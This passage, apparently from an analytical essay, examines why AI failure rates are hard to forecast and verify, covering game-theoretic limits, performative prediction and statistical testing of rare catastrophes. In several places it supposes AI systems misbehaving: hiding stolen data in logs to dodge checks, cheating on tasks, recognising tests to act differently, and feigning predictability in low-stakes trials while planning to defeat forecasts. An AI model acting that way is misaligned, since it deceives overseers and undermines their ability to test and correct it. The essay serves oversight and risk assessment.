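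If A predicts that B will play tails, A plays tails. If B foresees this, B plays heads, and A's prediction is wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random. But a perfectly rational player does this only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. For B to choose at random when it expects A to play heads with a probability of 0.127, for example, B's payoffs for the four possible outcomes must satisfy an exact equation. If those payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy it is zero.

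The general theorem relies on these assumptions:

- Two players repeatedly play a game with a finite number of moves. Apart from small differences in taste, one player's gain is the other's loss.
- In every equilibrium of the underlying game, each player uses every move with some probability.
- The differences in taste are private, and chance fixes them once, before play begins.
- The players are perfectly rational, give future rounds less weight than the present one, and learn only from each other's observed actions.

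For almost all tastes the players could have, at least one player then never learns to predict the other. Whatever learning method that player uses, its average squared error in forecasting the probabilities of the next move does not shrink to zero. The published paper's abstract describes these predictions as substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. An early draft claimed that at least one player's prediction fails in almost every period.

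The proof also has to cover players who plan ahead. If both players predicted well over a long stretch, neither could expect to gain much from the other, since one's gain is nearly the other's loss. Each would therefore have to keep randomising, because the opponent could exploit any predictable move. Randomising again requires an exact tie between options, which almost never happens.

### What the theorem allows an observer

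Foster and Young stress that only the players' predictions have to fail. An outsider may still find regularities in how often the players make each move. For example, if each player assumes that the other will make each move as often as it has in the past, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium even though the players never learn to predict each other. A failure rate is a frequency of this kind, so an outsider might be able to forecast it.

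A developer can also avoid having to predict an AI's behaviour by choosing at random. Suppose an AI can hide stolen data in either of two logs, and the developer has time to check only one. If the developer tries to guess which log the AI will use, the AI can learn from the developer's choices. If the developer tosses a fair coin instead, the check finds the data half the time, whichever log the AI uses and however clever it is.

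The theorem also does not cover developers who read a system's weights, because the players in it learn only from actions. Perfect rationality is another strong assumption. In 2003 Foster and Young showed that players whose choices are nearly optimal can stay close to an equilibrium most of the time.

### Stable forecasts and good ones

Perdomo and co-authors formalised the general problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their framework, each predictor produces its own distribution of outcomes once people start using it. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes this as a distribution shift in response to deployment. Publishing a behavioural forecast can therefore break the same-distribution assumption.

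A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that followed the original. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast, had it been issued instead, would have scored better on the outcomes it produced. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as a judgement made in hindsight and optimality as a counterfactual one.

Suppose a model cheats on 5% of tasks when the published forecast is below 20%, and on 60% when it is higher, perhaps because a high forecast leads it to treat cheating as normal. A forecast of either 5% or 60% will then be correct, and will stay correct for as long as the developer keeps publishing it. A developer who starts with 60% will see it confirmed every month, and the data will not show that publishing 5% would have reduced cheating by more than 90%.

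*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) found that a stable forecast can even be the worst one available. Perdomo gives an example in which an event is one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and very slightly more can pass every test of the kind he allows. Yet these forecasts are no better than a coin toss, and their average squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast produces here. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time and reduce the error to 0.01.

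The forecast with the lowest error may not be the one to publish. If forecasting a 100% failure rate made a system fail every time, the forecast would get a perfect score. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy therefore has a reason to make the system predictable, whether or not this makes it safe. Perdomo notes that the scoring can reward good outcomes instead. But a forecaster rewarded that way may publish a less accurate number because of its effect.

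### Keeping the forecast from the system

One way to restore predictability is to make sure the system cannot infer the forecast. A developer can keep the forecast out of the model's prompts and search the training data for it, but cannot easily stop the model from guessing it. In Scriven's example, an insurer rejects a driver after looking at his record. The driver can tell that the insurer expects an accident, and may drive more carefully as a result. Similarly, a model that detects it is in public use can infer that its forecast failure rate was low enough for release, and this may be enough for it to prove the forecast wrong.

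Testers who use sampling have a defence that Scriven's forecaster lacks, because they run the system instead of trying to reason out what it will do. If the system cannot tell tests from real use, anything it does to defy a guessed forecast will also show up in the tests. A system that always guesses that the forecast is "low", and therefore always fails, would fail all 10,000 tests, and the forecast failure rate would be 100%. To make the forecast wrong, the system has to recognise tests or find out something after they end, such as the published result.

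A developer can check much of what the system reads after the tests, at least if the system has no web access. It is harder to establish whether the system recognises tests, because measurements give only a lower bound on its ability to detect them. Limiting the system's computation also helps, since it stops the system from running thousands of copies of itself to estimate its own failure rate.

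### Measuring the reaction

If the system is likely to learn the forecast anyway, the developer can look for a smooth reaction. Testers can insert different forecasts into otherwise identical prompts and measure the failure rate for each. Suppose the rate never changes by more than s percentage points for each point of change in the forecast. If the system fails at rate r₀ after seeing the forecast q₀, and the developer then publishes r₀, the error is at most

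s × |r₀ − q₀|

For example, say the system fails in 4% of tests after seeing a forecast of 10%, and each one-point change in the forecast changes its failure rate by at most 0.1 points (s = 0.1). Publishing a forecast of 4% would then lead to a true failure rate between 3.4% and 4.6%. Chance error in the tests widens this range.

Such tests can find a jump but cannot rule one out, because it might lie between two of the forecasts the testers tried. They also show only how the system reacts to a number in its prompt. The same number might have a different effect if it came from training data, or if the system thought the testers had made it up.

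### Looking for a motive

The remaining condition is that the system has no motive to defeat the forecast. Scriven accepts that some people, such as the compulsive or the rationally benevolent, may be predictable even when they know the prediction. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, explains such reactions as agents changing their behaviour to reach their goals. He argues that only agents can react this way, but that in principle they need not be human. An AI whose goals have nothing to do with forecasts might therefore ignore them, although its users and developer could still react.

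A tester could look for a motive to defeat forecasts by telling a model which of two harmless options it is predicted to choose, then checking whether this makes the choice less likely. A few thousand trials would reveal a shift of five percentage points. Finding no shift would be evidence against a general urge to be unpredictable, but not against a motive that applies only when the stakes are high. Scriven advises a forecaster with secret knowledge of an opponent to save it until the gain is very large, because using the knowledge reveals it. By the same reasoning, a system with a motive to defeat its forecaster would do best to behave predictably in harmless trials. Records of what training rewarded, and white-box evidence about the system's goals, may be more informative than these trials.

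## How small the error margin must be, and whether testing can reach it

How small the error margin must be depends on how much harm a failure would cause. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum demand a provable margin for any system likely to be generally intelligent. Testing can establish one with relatively few tests when failures are common or easy to repair. When a single failure would be an irreversible disaster, establishing the margin usually takes more tests than anyone can run, even if the system never recognises a test or learns of the forecast.

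### What the decision requires

Suppose each use of a system is worth $1. If a failure costs $100 to put right, the system is worth using as long as it fails less than once in 100 uses, and about 300 clean tests would show this with 95% confidence. If a failure costs $10 billion, the system has to fail less than once in 10 billion uses, and showing that would take 30 billion clean tests. The rule is

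highest acceptable failure rate = value of one use / cost of one failure

A bad forecast of a minor fault may do little harm. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, but the company could count the cases after release and fix the cause. An irreversible failure cannot be corrected afterwards. The rule also relies on many successful uses making up for one failure, which makes little sense for a catastrophe that would end the benefits too.

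How small the error margin must be also depends on the alternatives. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. If surgeons make a certain serious mistake once in 1,000 operations, about 3,000 tests without that mistake would show that the robot makes it less often. But if the alternative is to wait a year for a safer system, the developer has to justify the whole risk, not just the difference from current practice.

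### 300 clean tests for every use

For an irreversible failure, the relevant number is the probability that it happens at all while the system is in use. Over N uses with failure rate p, this is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ N × p, when N × p is small

To keep it below 1%, p must be below 0.01/N. After n clean tests, the 95% upper limit on p is 3/n. Setting 3/n equal to 0.01/N gives

n = 300 × N

A million uses therefore require 300 million tests without a failure. If a test takes as much computation as a use, testing takes 300 times as much computation as the whole deployment. A grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also flag about 300,000 harmless answers. People would have to check every flagged answer, because the tests must contain no real failures.

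Conversely, 10,000 tests without a failure cover only 33 uses. That is far too few for a chatbot, but it may be enough for a system that a government consults ten times in a crisis, if the tests resemble those ten occasions.

Releasing the system gradually, to twice as many users at each stage, and counting use without failure as further evidence would be a poor way to avoid a first catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts with no opinion, and sees a system run for some time without failing, should give it only an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

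### Why aircraft software cannot be tested to one in a billion

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. A computer that just met this limit would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. A single failure would also be too little evidence for a precise estimate.

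A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

Systems that rarely receive input are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A flight controller, by contrast, receives at least ten inputs a second.

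Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough either. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and removing it helps less. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

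A fix can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini want a long period without failures after the last fix. This is especially difficult for AI, because retraining a model to remove one failure can change its behaviour elsewhere, and clean tests of the old version then provide little evidence about the new one.

### Why adding backups does not avoid the tests

Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of system failure could be as high as 1% per hour.

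Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs to test the assumption that versions fail independently. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are difficult for everybody, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

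Testers can find strong dependence this way, but they can't show that versions are independent enough. If two versions fail together on average once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. That result would not contradict an assumption of independence, even if independence implied a joint failure rate 1,000 times lower than the real one.

The same difficulty applies to layered safeguards around an AI, such as the four layers in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Multiplying the layers' failure rates doesn't give a reliable total without evidence about how often the layers fail together.

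### How regulators have lived with the limit

Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 each time a plant calls on its safety software. About 30,000 tests without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the software meets that limit. If the plant needs a lower risk, its designers have to add separate safety mechanisms instead of claiming a lower failure probability for the software.

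The certification guidance for aircraft software set no numerical requirement for software errors because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating them. Littlewood and Strigini object that this amounts to requiring a very low failure probability and then certifying the software by a method that cannot show that the software meets that requirement. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding safety level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

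The nuclear approach seems the better model for AI because it changes the system until the required failure rate is high enough to verify by testing. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. If that isolation works, misbehaviour in training does much less damage, so the developer can tolerate a higher failure rate from the model. But the isolation itself must then fail very rarely, and it helps less once people use the model for work that requires access to the outside world.

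### Conservative Bayesian inference

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of tests, but few assessors could defend a complete probability distribution over failure rates. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) suggests that they can more plausibly defend a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Conservative Bayesian inference turns a belief like this into a bound:

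1. State the partial belief and nothing more.
2. Consider every prior that agrees with it. There are infinitely many.
3. Update each prior on the test results using Bayes' rule.
4. Report the worst answer that any of them gives.

Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in a billion, but have no opinion about how high it could be otherwise. They want the chance of any failure in a million uses to be below 1%. The worst prior consistent with their belief puts 90% of its weight at exactly 1 in a billion and the other 10% at about 1 in 4.4 million. A system with the higher rate would have a 41% chance of passing 3.9 million tests without a failure, and then a 20% chance of failing during the million uses. This rate is the worst case because the tests would probably expose a much higher one, while a system with a much lower one would probably not fail during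 the million uses.

After 3.9 million clean tests, the probability of the higher rate is

(0.10 × 0.41) / (0.10 × 0.41 + 0.90 × 0.996) ≈ 4.4%

The chance of a failure in the next million uses is therefore 4.4% × 20%, plus about 0.1% from the lower rate, which comes to just under 1%. The table compares this with other starting points:

| What the assessors assume about the failure rate | Clean tests needed to cover a million uses |
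|---|---|
| Nothing (95% confidence bound) | 300 million |
| Uniform prior | 99 million |
| Jeffreys prior | 49 million |
| 50% confident it is at most 1 in a billion | 30 million |
| 90% confident it is at most 1 in a billion | 3.9 million |
| 99.1% confident it is at most 1 in a billion | None |

In the last row, the assessors already believe what they set out to show. However many tests the system passes, their worst-case confidence that its rate is at most 1 in a billion stays at 90%, because the remaining 10% of the probability might lie just above that rate.

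Assessors who can justify more about the prior get a less pessimistic result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that this result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as they specify more of the prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent, which would suit AI evaluations with many variations on one scenario.

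### Where the prior belief could come from

A developer might point to its record. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past applications, and the assessors began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed again at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If all eight predecessors were successes, the estimated probability that the new model will be one too is 90%. A success here means a failure rate of at most 1 in a billion, and confirming that for one model takes about 3 billion uses without a failure, each of them graded. The new model must also be similar enough to its predecessors for their record to count. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software, and a model with new abilities may differ from its predecessor in the ways that make it dangerous.

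Assessors can sometimes argue that an ordinary program is simple enough to have no faults. They can hardly argue this about a language model, because a model that samples its answers usually gives some probability to even very strange ones. The argument is more plausible for a small program that blocks certain actions. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proofs and reliability calculations are practical only if engineers design the system for them, with few interacting parts. Even then, a correct proof may rest on a wrong description of the real system.

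White-box evidence could in principle support the belief too, but no current method has shown an error rate anywhere near 1 in a billion on trained models. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Current AI testing gives no reason to be more optimistic.

### What developers and regulators state in 2026

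Some developers have begun to adopt the safety case from older industries. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a safety case has to show that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". This leaves open how much risk is acceptable, which AI companies mostly describe in words rather than numbers.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the training team must write a dissent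 report that independently assesses the risk, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

Under these rules, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. But neither news report mentions a maximum probability of catastrophe, and the guidelines cover only training. For deployment, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that the risks from highly capable models be "sufficiently minimized", and the company's reviews in November judged whether its combined protections were "sufficient". One reviewer could take "sufficient" to mean a risk of 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million.

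Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage human efforts also used a verbal grade, calling the risk very low but not negligible. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks and to allow a safety margin, but it accepts estimates in words as well as numbers. A company can therefore follow the code without giving a figure that later events could contradict.

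OpenAI's most recent proposal attaches a number to capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing one. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Even a perfect measure of capability would show only when a developer needs stronger evidence of safety, not how strong that evidence must be.

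### Whether a rough number is better than none

Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers assess every other part of a system numerically. They recommend at least calculating how the total risk changes under pessimistic assumptions about the software. One way to do this is to count every case in which an assumption fails as a failure of the system:

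overall risk ≤ risk if the assumption holds + probability that it does not hold

Suppose 10,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate at 0.03% or less, and the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The overall limit is then 1.03%, and nearly all of it comes from the developer's guess. Writing the guess down shows that it is the weakest part of the evidence, and that money would do more good spent on investigating it than on further tests.

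Other people may mistake 1.03% for a measurement. Butler and Finelli warn that experimenters can check a reliability model only where failures are common enough to observe, and that a model that passes may still be wrong about much rarer failures. A company under pressure to release could also adjust its guess until the total met the threshold. There was a reasonable case for leaving figures out of the aviation guidance when its drafters didn't trust them.

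But a verbal grade such as "sufficient" relies on the same guess and hides it. Someone writing a dissent report can argue that the chance that the model recognises the test is 5%, not 1%, and show what follows, but a verbal grade is much harder to argue with. A rough number is therefore better than none if the developer gives it as a range and separates what it measured from what it assumed.

Experience can correct a risk estimate only where failures are frequent. If a company puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million and the true risk is 1 in 100, it still has a 99% chance of getting through the year without one, which would seem to confirm its estimate. The company can learn much more from events common enough to count, such as a monitor missing a planted violation or a test agent getting out of its sandbox.
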